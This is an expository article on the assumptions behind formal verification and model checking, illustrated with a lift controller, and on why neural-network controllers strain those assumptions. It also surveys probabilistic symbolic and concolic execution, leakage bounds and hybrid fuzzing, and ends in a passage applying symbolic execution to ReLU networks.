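# Formal verification and probabilistic concolic execution: what they assume, and where learned systems break the assumptions

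## What a verifier needs before it can start

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every behaviour the model allows. In testing, an engineer runs the system on some inputs and observes what happens. Tests find many faults, but they cannot rule out a fault on an input that nobody tried. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification for this reason.

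Model checking is one automatic method, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and checks whether the property holds in them. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, dates the first publications to 1981, one by Clarke and Emerson and one by Queille and Sifakis. Concolic execution, a related method, runs a program on a concrete input while recording the symbolic conditions that determined its path.

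People developed these methods for circuits, protocols and device drivers, whose designs were written down. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes it down. Much of the resulting difficulty lies in supplying the inputs a verifier needs before it can begin a proof search.

### Three inputs and two answers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification problem by three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no if it does not. A no usually comes with a counterexample, an execution of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also supply a proof with a yes.

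Wing writes nearly the same scheme as E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment, M is the system, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The contents of E depend on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. For a controller, E is whatever the controller acts on and gets its readings from, so the two form a closed loop.

Both answers are about the models and may not hold for the machine. A small example shows where this question arises.

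### A lift with twelve states

The state of a lift that serves three floors can be described by three facts: the floor the car is at or last passed, whether the door is open, and whether the car is moving. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The property Φ is that the car never moves with its door open, which rules out three of the twelve states, one for each floor. *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* (2019) has a similar requirement for a more detailed lift: the doors shall be closed whenever the car is between floors.

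S is the controller. When the car is still and the door is shut, the controller may open the door or start the motor. When the door is open, the controller may only shut it. When the car is moving, the controller brings it to a neighbouring floor and either stops there or carries on. E consists of passengers, who may call the lift to any floor at any time, and a door and motor that do what the controller commands. Because passengers may or may not call, a state can have several outgoing transitions, and the checker has to follow them all. The states and transitions together make up the state graph.

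The checker keeps a record of the states it has seen and a queue of states it has not examined. It starts from the state where the car is stopped at floor 1 with the door shut. At each step it takes the next state from the queue and checks whether Φ is true in it. If Φ is false, the checker stops and reports the path that led to that state. Otherwise it adds to the queue every successor it has not seen. If the queue empties, the checker answers yes, because Φ is true in every reachable state.

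For the controller just described, the queue is empty after nine states, and Φ is true in all nine. The three bad states are part of the state space, but no transition leads to them.

Suppose a programmer forgets to check the door before starting the motor. On each floor, the graph gains a transition from "still, open" to "moving, open". The checker takes the floor 1 states from its queue in the order "still, shut", "still, open", "moving, shut" and "moving, open", and the fourth is a violation. In the two-step counterexample, the door opens and then the motor starts. Merz points out that searching with a queue in this way finds a violation at the smallest possible depth, which makes the failure easier to understand.

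Φ here is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens), and a checker can refute it by finding one bad state. Other requirements are liveness properties (something good eventually happens), such as "the lift eventually serves every call". No single state can refute a liveness property, so the checker has to look for an endless run in which a call is never answered. It still bases its verdict on simple facts that it can read off each state, but the search takes more work. In Merz's measurements on a six-floor lift, the safety checks took about 10 seconds and the liveness property took about 77.

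Twelve states are trivial to check, but every fact added to the model multiplies the number. Adding one call button per floor, each pressed or not, would turn 12 states into 96. Merz's lift has 6,151 states with four floors, 35,721 with five and 194,556 with six, and the three-floor model in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* has about 12,000. A modern computer would easily beat the timings in Merz's 2008 chapter, but the number of states would still grow as fast. Tripakis (2019) explains in *Formal Verification* that the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables and processes. This is usually called state explosion.

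### How far to trust a verdict

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. The search of the twelve-state lift is both sound and complete.

Larger problems require compromises, such as one Merz describes that saves memory by storing a short code for each state instead of the state itself. Two different states can share a code, in which case the checker skips one of them and any states reachable only through it. The violations it reports are still real, but it may wrongly conclude that a property holds, so the method is no longer sound.

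An incomplete verifier can fail to give an answer. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that, on a benchmark where a neural network controls a car's emergency brake, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided.

An over-approximation is a description that includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. The lift model is one, because it does not record the car's direction. In the model, a car that passes floor 2 on its way up may turn back to floor 1 without stopping, which a real lift does not do. Φ holds for every behaviour in the model, so it holds for every real one. If the property were "the car never turns round without stopping", the checker would report a spurious counterexample, which is one that no real lift could produce.

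If a model over-approximates a system by allowing behaviours the system never shows, a proof of safety still holds for the system, though false alarms can waste an engineer's time. Leaving out a real behaviour is worse, because that behaviour may be the unsafe one and the proof can then be false. Experts have traditionally written these models by hand, but AI agents now write some of them. *Specula* (2026), a paper on AI-written specifications of system code, cites a benchmark in which coding agents' models passed syntax and runtime checks and reproduced known bugs in five real systems. In its own work with large codebases, however, the generated models often omitted important behaviours and also allowed states the system never reaches.

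### What the search takes for granted

The lift check went through because three conditions held, one for each input.

The state assumption is that the system's behaviours can be laid out as states or paths that a program can search with the time and memory available. The simplest form is a finite list of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, leaves it to the user to make sure the list is finite. A counter without an upper limit could keep the exploration going forever, so the modelling library used in the tutorial stops at a set size. A verifier can also work with an infinite set, but it needs a finite description of the set that it can compute with. Concolic execution, for example, depends on using one formula to stand for infinitely many inputs.

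The environment assumption is that E is consistent and covers everything that will happen to the system. Contradictory requirements remove behaviours from the model. For example, if E contains both "a passenger holds the door open for as long as the car is at floor 2" and "the door always shuts within a second", no run that visits floor 2 satisfies both, so any safety claim about floor 2 will pass verification. Tripakis warns that a model can also formally satisfy a temporal property if it deadlocks every time it violates the property, because the standard reading counts only infinite runs. Checking for deadlocks first avoids this problem.

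Coverage is harder to secure, because no check inside the model can reveal what the model leaves out. If only the controller can open the door in a model of a lift, the checker may correctly find that the door can never be open between floors. A passenger can still put the real lift into that state by forcing the door.

The correctness assumption is that the verifier can evaluate the correctness condition in any state the search reaches. For the lift, this means comparing two facts, whether the door is open and whether the lift is moving. For a liveness property, it means evaluating the formula's elementary statements in each state. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that most verification efforts need a specification that reflects the requirements, largely regardless of the technique.

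A formula that a program can evaluate may still be the wrong formula. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a formula an AI model generates from written requirements may be syntactically valid yet misstate the requirement or drop an important exception. For example, "the car never moves with its door open" might drop an exception if the lift is meant to creep the last few centimetres to floor level while the door is opening. More generally, Wing notes that verification assumes that E and P are correct, and that engineers may have to revise either along the way.

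This grouping follows the S, E, Φ scheme of Seshia and colleagues, who themselves list five challenges for verifying AI:

- modelling the environment;
- writing the formal specification;
- modelling systems that learn;
- building engines that can design and verify at the required scale, which includes generating suitable data;
- designing systems so that they are correct by construction.

Environment modelling and specification correspond directly to the environment and correctness assumptions. Modelling learning systems and building scalable engines both bear on the state assumption, because a verifier can make little use of a representation it cannot search. Correct-by-construction design differs in making verification part of building the system, but it also needs all three assumptions.

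### Networks, policies and chance

A few more definitions are necessary before a learned component can enter the lift. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a network as a stack of layers, each of which computes f(Ax + b) from its input x, where A is a matrix of weights, b a list of constants and f an activation function. In a ReLU network, f is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Bollig's small example has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

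ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

This network computes the larger of its two inputs. For 3 and 2, the three terms are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights to numbers like 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. It seems to approximate the same function, but a reader can no longer tell from the weights what it computes, even though it has only three hidden units.

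A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to choose an action from an observation. In the lift it might take the current floor and the pressed buttons and return "up", "down", "stay" or "open".

Where chance matters, the state graph needs probabilities. A Markov decision process has states, actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each of those actions. Volk and colleagues illustrate it with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but when it shows a basket the player chooses which fruit to take. A reduced game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

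A Markov chain is a Markov decision process with only one choice in each state, so chance alone decides what comes next. If the player follows a fixed policy, such as always picking from the fullest tree and taking apples when there is a tie, the orchard game becomes a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. A model checker can use this chain to compute the probability of winning under that policy, or it can leave the choices open and compute the highest probability that any policy could achieve. For these models, the property usually sets a threshold, for example that the probability of a bad state stays below one in a million.

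### The same lift with a camera

Now let a network that reads a camera image replace the lift's controller. The camera looks at the door, and the network decides from the picture whether to start the motor. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes one step of such a loop as

s′ = f(s, C(P(s)))

where s is the present state, P the camera that turns it into an image, C the network that turns the image into an action, and f the physics that produces the next state s′. The car and the door are the same as before, and so is Φ.

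C makes the state assumption hard to meet. Seshia and colleagues consider a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values, and networks with up to 60 million parameters. The lift still has its twelve states, but nobody has a short list of the transitions out of them, because each one depends on what the network does with every image the camera might deliver there. If the network keeps learning after installation, the transitions can also change after the proof, and the engineer must either allow for that in advance or verify again as the system learns.

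P involves the environment assumption. A verifier needs a formula to compute what a camera would output for a whole set of states, and a real camera doesn't provide one, so engineers replace it with a learned image generator. Akinwande and colleagues call modelling the environment the main obstacle in this kind of verification, and say that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model of sensor and scene is faithful. That model may omit a dirty lens or a coat caught in the door.

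The old remedy of over-approximation does not help much here. If E allows any image in any state, some image will very probably make the network start the motor with the door open, and the checker will report it even if no camera could ever take that picture. Seshia and colleagues expect such environment models to produce so many spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Probabilities would narrow E down, but probabilities learned from data are only estimates, and the verifier has to treat them as estimates.

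Progress on the search itself has been quicker. By combining several analyses, Akinwande and colleagues decided the whole braking benchmark, 38% of which had been undecided. They also decided over 80% of the state space in the colour version, which had no previously reported results. A decided region is one either proved safe or found unsafe, and both verdicts concern the system with the generated images.

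The correctness assumption holds for the lift as a whole, because Φ describes the door and the motor, not the picture. Wing calls this kind of property system-level. The assumption fails for a guarantee about the network alone, such as that it reports an open door exactly when the image shows one, because no one has a formula for "the image shows an open door". Bollig makes the same point about pictures of dogs, and adds that if we had such a formula, we would probably not need the network.

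One can specify local robustness, the property that the network's answer does not change within a small region around a given image. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, doubt that this is evidence for the safety of a whole vehicle. They think some vision components may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for safety, while planning components may have usable properties to verify. The lift example supports their doubt, since a network can be robust around an image of an open door and still classify the door as shut.

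## Concolic execution and the probability of a path

A checker can visit all twelve states of a small lift, but a program that reads two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many for any computer to try. Many of those inputs make the program take the same branches, and symbolic execution treats them as one group. It runs the program on symbols instead of values, so one run represents all inputs that take the same path.

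*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) dates symbolic execution to the mid-1970s. The classic account is King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976). King represents each input as a symbol such as α. If x holds α, the assignment z = x + 3 stores the formula α + 3 in z. Each run also carries a path condition, a formula that is true of exactly the inputs that follow the path. It starts as "true". At an if-statement, a theorem prover checks whether the path condition already settles the test. If it does, only one branch is possible. Otherwise, the execution splits in two, with one copy adding the test to its path condition and the other adding the test's negation.

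The result is a tree of paths. King points out that at least one ordinary input follows every completed path, and that no input satisfies the path conditions of two paths. The paths therefore divide the inputs into separate groups, and a computer can count the inputs in each.

### The concolic loop

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on actual numbers and keeps the formulas alongside them. An early tool of this kind was DART, which Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen presented in *DART* (2005) for programs written in C. They introduce it with a short function, here in simplified notation:

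```
h(x, y):
    if x ≠ y:
        if 2 * x = x + 10:
            crash
    return 0
```

The function crashes only if x is 10 and y is something else. The tool finds this in two runs:

1. It picks random inputs, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, and runs the function. The two numbers differ, 2x is not x + 10, and the function returns normally.
2. During the run it records each test in terms of the inputs. The path condition is x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10.
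3. It keeps the first part and negates the last, which gives x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10.
4. It passes this formula to a constraint solver, which returns x = 10. Nothing requires a new y, so y keeps its old value.
5. It runs the function on 10 and 889801541, and the function crashes.

If the second run had ended normally, the tool would have gone back one branch and queried the solver for an input with x = y, which would take the third and last path.

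Random 32-bit inputs have about a one in four billion chance of triggering the crash on each try. Another example in the same paper is an air-conditioner controller that fails if it receives message 3 (the door has closed) and then message 0 (the room is hot). The chance of drawing that pair at random is one in 2⁶⁴, and random testing had not found the failure after hours. The concolic search found it in seven runs and less than a second.

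The actual numbers also help where the solver is too weak. Suppose a program first tests whether x³ > 0, and the solver can only handle linear formulas, in which no input is multiplied by another or by itself. A purely symbolic tool gets stuck at that test. DART evaluates the test using the actual value of x, follows the branch the program takes, and goes on collecting conditions from later tests. It also sets a flag to record that it skipped a condition.

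Godefroid and colleagues prove that if the tool reports a bug, some input triggers it. If the search ends without reporting a bug or setting the flag, the tool has run every path and no input leads to the error. Otherwise the tool keeps running until someone stops it. They use the word "sound" to mean that reported bugs are real. For a verifier, soundness means that the error can't occur if the search ends with no bug reported and no flag set.

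### Counting the inputs on a path

Ordinary symbolic execution establishes whether a path is possible. Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, also calculate how likely it is. If every input is equally likely, the probability of a path with path condition π is

P(π) = #(π) / #(D)

where #(π) is the number of inputs that satisfy π and #(D) is the number of all possible inputs. Logicians call a solution of a formula a model, so the name for finding #(π) is model counting.

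Suppose that x and y in the function h each range from 1 to 1,000, which makes a million possible inputs. The three paths then divide up as follows:

| Path condition | Result | Inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = y | returns | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10 | crashes | 999 | 0.000999 |
| x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10 | returns | 998,001 | 0.998001 |

The path probabilities add up to 1, because each input follows exactly one path. A tool can also compute a path's probability by multiplying the probability of each branch given the earlier ones. The test x ≠ y succeeds with probability 0.999. Among the inputs that pass it, 2x = x + 10 holds for one in a thousand, so the path's probability is again 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999.

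Geldenhuys and colleagues calculate probabilities branch by branch, which reduces the counting. Once the tool has computed the probability of one side of a test, it gets the other by subtraction. It can also leave out conditions that don't affect the test. If the path condition is x > 10, y > 10 and z > x, and the next test is z = 5, the counter can ignore y. In two of their examples the analysis took about seven times as long without this shortcut. The size of the ranges made no difference to the running time. One analysis took 57 seconds whether the values went up to 9 or up to 499.

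Unlikely paths can point to bugs. The same researchers looked for the least likely sequences of four calls to a binary tree, a data structure that keeps values in order. One of those sequences inserted a value and then deleted it three times. Its low probability was unexpected, because the first deletion should have emptied the tree, and deleting from an empty tree ought to be common. The researchers found that the code never deleted the root of the tree. Earlier work had used the same code as a test subject without anyone noticing the bug.

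### Random choices inside the program

So far, only the inputs have been random, but some programs also make random choices. *What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2018) defines a probabilistic form of concolic execution that allows for such choices.

The state of a run is a pair Π = (σ, ζ). The concrete part σ gives each variable its actual value, and the symbolic part ζ gives it a formula over the input symbols. Each step takes a program S in state Π to the remaining program S′ in state Π′ with probability p, and may add a condition π.

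For an ordinary statement p is 1. An if-statement also has probability 1, and it adds the test or its negation to the path condition, depending on which is true of σ. A random branch has the form "pif q then S₁ else S₂". The run continues with S₁ with probability q and with S₂ with probability 1 − q, and the path condition stays as it was. For a complete run of n steps,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ  and  π = π₁ ∧ π₂ ∧ … ∧ πₙ

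where ∧ means "and".

For example, suppose a program answers "no" if x is 50 or less, and otherwise answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. If x starts with the concrete value 70 and the symbolic value α, and the program answers "yes", the run has path condition α > 50 from the if-statement and probability 0.9 from the random branch.

That 0.9 is the probability of the run for any input above 50. The path's overall probability also depends on how likely such an input is. If x is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 100, then 50 of the 100 inputs satisfy the path condition, so the path has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

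### What a query reveals about a ship

Sweet and colleagues use this method to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. In their scenario, several countries have ships near some islands after a natural disaster. A coordinator needs to find ships for an evacuation. Each country wants to keep its ships' positions private, so the coordinator may only ask questions such as "is this ship within four steps of this point?", where a step is one unit north, south, east or west.

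The measure of leakage is vulnerability, the probability that someone who has seen the answer guesses the secret correctly in one try. A system can refuse a query if the vulnerability after answering it would exceed some limit. An estimate that is too low could lead the system to answer a dangerous query, so it needs an upper bound on the vulnerability.

If the answer to a question about a single point is yes, the ship is in a diamond of 41 grid points. In the example each point has probability 0.01 before the question, which makes 0.41 for the whole diamond. After the answer, each point has probability 0.01/0.41 = 0.024, or one in 41. In more complicated cases the analysis only knows limits for these quantities, and the bound becomes

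V ≤ p_max / m_min

where p_max is the highest probability that any one point could have and m_min is the lowest that all the points together could have. The total m_min is at least the lowest probability of a point times the smallest possible number of points. Showing that more points are possible therefore lowers the bound.

The worked example asks whether the ship is within four steps of either of two points, and the answer is yes. The possible positions form two overlapping diamonds. One analysis describes this shape exactly with convex polyhedra, regions with straight edges at any angle, but it is slow. A much faster one uses intervals, which can only describe a rectangular box. The box here has 135 points, many of them outside both diamonds. The interval analysis guarantees only that at least 55 of the 135 are possible, and it puts the probability of each between 0.01 and 0.02. The bound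 on the vulnerability is then 0.02/0.55 = 0.036. (Sweet and colleagues print this division once as 0.02/0.75, which would be 0.027, but their result of 0.036 is right.)

Sampling is one way to improve on the figure of 55 with little computation. The researchers draw 1,000 random points from the box and run the query on each. The query returns yes for 570 of them. From these counts they report a 90% credible interval of 0.53 to 0.60, a range that contains the true fraction with 90% probability given the samples. Multiplying this range by 135 gives between 72 and 81 possible points, and the bound falls to 0.02/0.72 = 0.028. An exact calculation gives an interval that starts nearer 0.54, so the reported lower end of 0.53 is conservative.

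Concolic execution gets at the number differently. The tool picks a random point in the box, runs the query on it, and tries another if the answer is no. Suppose it picks a position near the first of the two points, (x₁, y₁). The run produces the path condition

|x − x₁| + |y − y₁| ≤ 4

and a model counter finds that 41 points satisfy it. One successful run has thus established 41 possible positions with certainty. On its own this is no help here, because the interval analysis had already guaranteed 55.

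It does help when combined with sampling. The 41 points need no more testing, so the tool can ignore any samples that fall among them and estimate only the other 94. If the samples spread evenly over the box, about 700 of the 1,000 land among those 94, and about 38% of the 700 are hits. The 90% interval for that fraction is roughly 0.35 to 0.41, or 33 to 39 points. Adding the 41 gives the published range of 74 to 80, and the bound becomes 0.02/0.74 = 0.027.

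| Method | Points at least | Bound on vulnerability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 55 | 0.036 | certain |
| Intervals and one concolic run | 55 | 0.036 | certain |
| Intervals and sampling | 72 | 0.028 | 90% |
| Intervals, concolic run and sampling | 74 | 0.027 | 90% |
| Polyhedra | 77 | 0.026 | certain |

The true number is 77. The published figures fit two points six steps apart. Each point's diamond contains 41 positions and the two diamonds share five, so together they cover 41 + 41 − 5 = 77. In principle, exploring the path for a ship near the second point but not the first would add the missing 36 positions without the need for sampling.

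Even the polyhedra give a somewhat loose bound. If the coordinator starts with no idea where the ship is, all 77 positions are equally likely after the answer, so the real chance of guessing right is 1/77, or 0.013. The bound is twice as high because p_max is 0.02. Apparently, this is because the analysis adds up the two halves of the query and has to allow for points that both halves cover.

### Speed compared with polyhedra

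For their timing tests, Sweet and colleagues asked whether a ship was near any of up to five islands, and raised the confidence for sampling to 99.9%. Intervals alone always gave a bound of 1, which is useless. With one island, polyhedra took about 0.95 seconds. Concolic execution gave the same answer in 0.19 seconds, and sampling came within a few millionths of it in 0.15 seconds. With five islands and a more precise setting, polyhedra took over two minutes, while the slowest of the new methods took less than six seconds. All the new methods came within about 0.00003 of the polyhedra's answer.

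Another analysis covered a complete evacuation with three ships and seven pairs of queries, where the secret consisted of nine numbers. The analysis using polyhedra had not finished after five minutes. Sampling took 1.5 seconds, concolic execution took 16.7 and the two together took 17.5. The bounds were about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ for either of these two methods alone and 1 × 10⁻²⁴ for both together.

Concolic execution was thus eleven times slower than sampling and gave a slightly worse bound. Most of the extra time went on counting solutions. However, the bound from concolic execution is certain, while a bound from sampling has a small chance of being wrong. Sweet and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on a laptop, so small differences in time mean little, but the gap between six seconds and two minutes is too large to be an accident. For the three-ship case there is no exact answer to compare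 with, and the bounds could be far above the true value.

### Sampling paths, unknown inputs and fuzzing

*Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, estimates how often a program fails when it has too many paths to explore them all. The tool samples paths by choosing a side at random at each branch, in proportion to the number of inputs that go each way. After exploring some paths, it subtracts their inputs from the counts so that it never samples those paths again.

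The example program takes three inputs, x and two others, each an integer from 1 to 1,000. It fails only if all three are 500, which is one combination in a billion. Of those billion combinations, 50 million have x ≤ 50 and take a harmless path. Another 949 million, with x above 50 but not equal to 500, are also harmless. The remaining million have x = 500. At first, the tool has a one in 1,000 chance of exploring this last group. The chance rises to one in 51 once the tool has explored and removed the 949 million, and to certainty once it has also removed the 50 million. Ordinary sampling did not find the failure in 20,000 tries.

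The final estimate combines exact results for the explored inputs with a statistical estimate for the rest. On NASA software that handles aborts during a spacecraft's ascent, this method took 42 seconds, while an analysis of all 3,754 paths took 630. The full analysis put the chance of an abort command at about 2 in 100 million. The quick estimate implies about 1 in 7,500, which is thousands of times too high but still within the requested accuracy of 0.001. An estimate with that accuracy can show that a failure is rarer than one in a thousand, but it cannot support a claim about one in a million. On a sorting program, the method took about twice as long as the exact analysis.

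The tool can also give a wrong verdict. In one test, it checked whether a robot that succeeds 0.41% of the time had a success rate of at least 0.31%, and it wrongly concluded that the rate was lower after 100 failures in a row. Filieri and colleagues attributed the error to chance, and a larger sample corrected it. At that success rate, though, 100 trials all fail about two times in three.

All of these calculations treat the inputs as random. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (Susag, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) deals with programs that make random choices but whose inputs are unknown. It uses one kind of symbol for inputs, which can take any value, and another for random draws, whose distribution is known. The probability of a path is then a formula that may contain the inputs, and a solver checks whether a claim about that probability holds for all inputs.

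They illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another with a goat behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Let α be the contestant's first choice and δ the door with the car. For any α, exactly one of the three equally likely values of δ matches it, so the first choice is right with probability 1/3. The tool proves that switching wins with probability 2/3 for every α, so the result doesn't depend on how the contestant chooses.

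This can be a great advantage over listing states. Susag and colleagues compared their symbolic tool with the model checker Storm on a randomised test of whether one matrix is the product of two others. With 2 × 2 matrices whose entries were 1 or 2, Storm took about 3 seconds. When the entries could also be 3, it had produced no result after 14 hours. The symbolic tool took 75 seconds to cover all 32-bit integers. Storm is not designed for unknown inputs, so the researchers had to encode them as a choice among all possible values. The comparison therefore reflects the representation more than the quality of either tool.

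Finally, fuzzing uses probability only to set priorities. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It is fast, but it rarely gets past a test that very few inputs satisfy, such as a comparison with a particular string. Concolic execution can get past such tests but is far slower. *Send Hardest Problems My Way* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 1,654 seconds per input for concolic execution in an existing system. The paper's system, DigFuzz, reserves concolic execution for the paths that look hardest for the fuzzer.

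DigFuzz estimates how hard a path is for the fuzzer to reach from how often the fuzzer has taken each branch. If the fuzzer has taken one side of a branch 300 times and the other 700 times, DigFuzz gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If the fuzzer has never taken one side in n tries, DigFuzz gives that side 3/n, a standard upper limit at 95% confidence, provided that n is more than 30. It multiplies the probabilities along each unexplored path and sends the path with the lowest product to the concolic tool.

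These estimates are rough. A fuzzer favours inputs that have reached new code, so its runs are not a random sample of ordinary use. Multiplying the branch probabilities also treats the branches as independent. This may not matter much if the estimates are only used to rank paths. In tests on 118 programs, with three attempts at each, DigFuzz found vulnerabilities at least once in 81 programs, compared with 75 for Driller, an earlier hybrid fuzzer, and 73 for the fuzzer alone. The gain is modest, and most of the bugs did not need concolic execution.

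### Loops, guards, distributions and output tests

King noted that most programs have an infinite tree of paths, because a loop can repeat any number of times. Tools therefore stop at a fixed depth. Filieri and colleagues call the paths cut off at that depth "grey" and count their inputs separately. If grey paths have a total probability of 0.02, the true probability of failure could be up to 0.02 higher than the probability of the failures found so far. Susag and colleagues have to fix loop limits and array lengths, and they could check their randomised sorting program only for arrays of five numbers. If their tool stops before it has explored every path, it still gives a valid lower bound on a probability. This bound can refute a claim that an error has at most a certain probability, but it cannot prove the claim.

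Even with limits on loops, the number of paths can grow very quickly, which is the path version of state explosion. In one test of a security protocol, DART needed 5 runs to cover everything that could happen in a single call, 85 for two calls and 6,260 for three. With four calls it found an attack, but only after 328,459 runs. *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, a later paper by Godefroid, one of DART's creators, says that running all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs.

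The solver and the counter must also be able to handle the program's tests, or guards. The counter that Geldenhuys and colleagues use accepts linear conditions on integers. Sweet and colleagues likewise exclude division and the multiplication of two variables from their language. DART's fallback to an actual number works for finding bugs, because running the program shows whether a bug is real, but it would make a count wrong. If the tool leaves x³ > 0 out of the path condition, the formula also covers negative values of x, which take the other branch, and the count comes out too high. In the ship example, a count that is too high makes a query look safer than it is.

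The probability of a path also depends on the distribution of inputs. With sides drawn at random from −1,000 to 1,000, Geldenhuys and colleagues calculate that a program for classifying triangles receives an equilateral one about once in eight million times. A pupil doing geometry homework would enter one much more often. The count of equilateral inputs is exact in both cases, but the probability calculated from it applies only to the random inputs. Similarly, the bound on guessing a ship's position holds for a coordinator who initially knows only the general region. Someone who has seen the ship leave port could guess better. Susag and colleagues' method needs no distribution for the inputs, but it still needs one for the random draws.

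Finally, the tool has to tell whether a run ended in the outcome of interest. DART checks for a crash or a failed assertion, and Sweet and colleagues compare the query's output with a given answer. A computer can do either check without human help after each of the thousands of runs that sampling requires. For a program that looks for open doors in pictures, concolic execution may still be able to count the inputs that lead to the answer "open", but it can't determine how many of those answers are wrong.

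## Applying concolic execution to a neural network

A network that looks for open doors in pictures is a program, so a concolic tool can run it on an image and collect formulas as it runs. However, path conditions consist of branch tests, and networks usually have no branches. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) get around this for ReLU networks by rewriting each unit as an if-statement. A unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise, and an input's activation pattern is the set of units that are on for that input. Two inputs follow the same path through the rewritten program exactly when they have the same activation pattern.

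Feed-forward networks avoid some of the problems with ordinary programs. Data in them only flows from input to output, so they have no loops, and a tool never has to cut a path off at a fixed depth. The guards are also easy for solvers because, within one pattern, every unit either copies its weighted sum or outputs 0, which makes each sum a linear formula in the network's inputs. The main remaining problem is the number of paths.

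### Two units, three paths

Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Two units allow four patterns. If a weighted sum of exactly zero counts as on, the patterns are:

| h₁ | h₂ | Path condition | Output y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x < 1 | x | 1/4 |
| on | on | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 2 − x | 1/4 |
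| off | on | x < 0 and x ≥ 1 | – | 0 |

No number is both below 0 and at least 1, so the last pattern is infeasible. The probabilities depend on the assumption that every x in the range is equally likely. Since x is a real number, the tool measures lengths instead of counting inputs. For example, the first path condition covers a length of 2 out of 4.

The concolic loop finds the feasible patterns in three runs. Suppose it starts with x = −1, which leaves both units off. Negating the last test gives x < 0 and x ≥ 1, and the solver finds no solution. Negating the first test instead gives x ≥ 0, and the solver returns, say, x = 0, which turns on only h₁. Negating the last test of that run gives x ≥ 1, and the solver returns x = 1, which turns on both units and leaves no branch untried.

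Suppose that y must never exceed 0.5. The tool adds y > 0.5 to each path condition and solves again. With both units off, y is 0, so there is no violation. With only h₁ on, y equals x, so every x between 0.5 and 1 is a violation. With both on, y equals 2 − x, so every x from 1 up to 1.5 is a violation. The two intervals have a combined length of 1 out of 4, so the network violates the property with probability 1/4.

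This answer is exact, and in principle the same steps work for any ReLU network. With more inputs, the intervals become regions with flat sides and the lengths become volumes. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses symbolic execution to turn a network into an equivalent decision structure, similar to a decision tree, and removes the infeasible paths. A computer can then compare the structures of two networks to find exactly where the networks disagree. The paper's worked example is a small network for "exclusive or". In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

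### How many patterns can occur

ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision, is a standard test case for verifiers. Each network takes five inputs, such as the speed of a nearby aircraft, and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. These 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Far fewer are feasible. In a single layer, each unit switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero. With one input, this happens at a point, with two inputs along a line, and with three inputs on a plane. Each unit thus makes one straight cut through the space of inputs, and each region between the cuts has its own pattern. For n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

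C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For the two-unit network this gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is the number of patterns found above. A single layer of 300 units on five inputs could have at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns.

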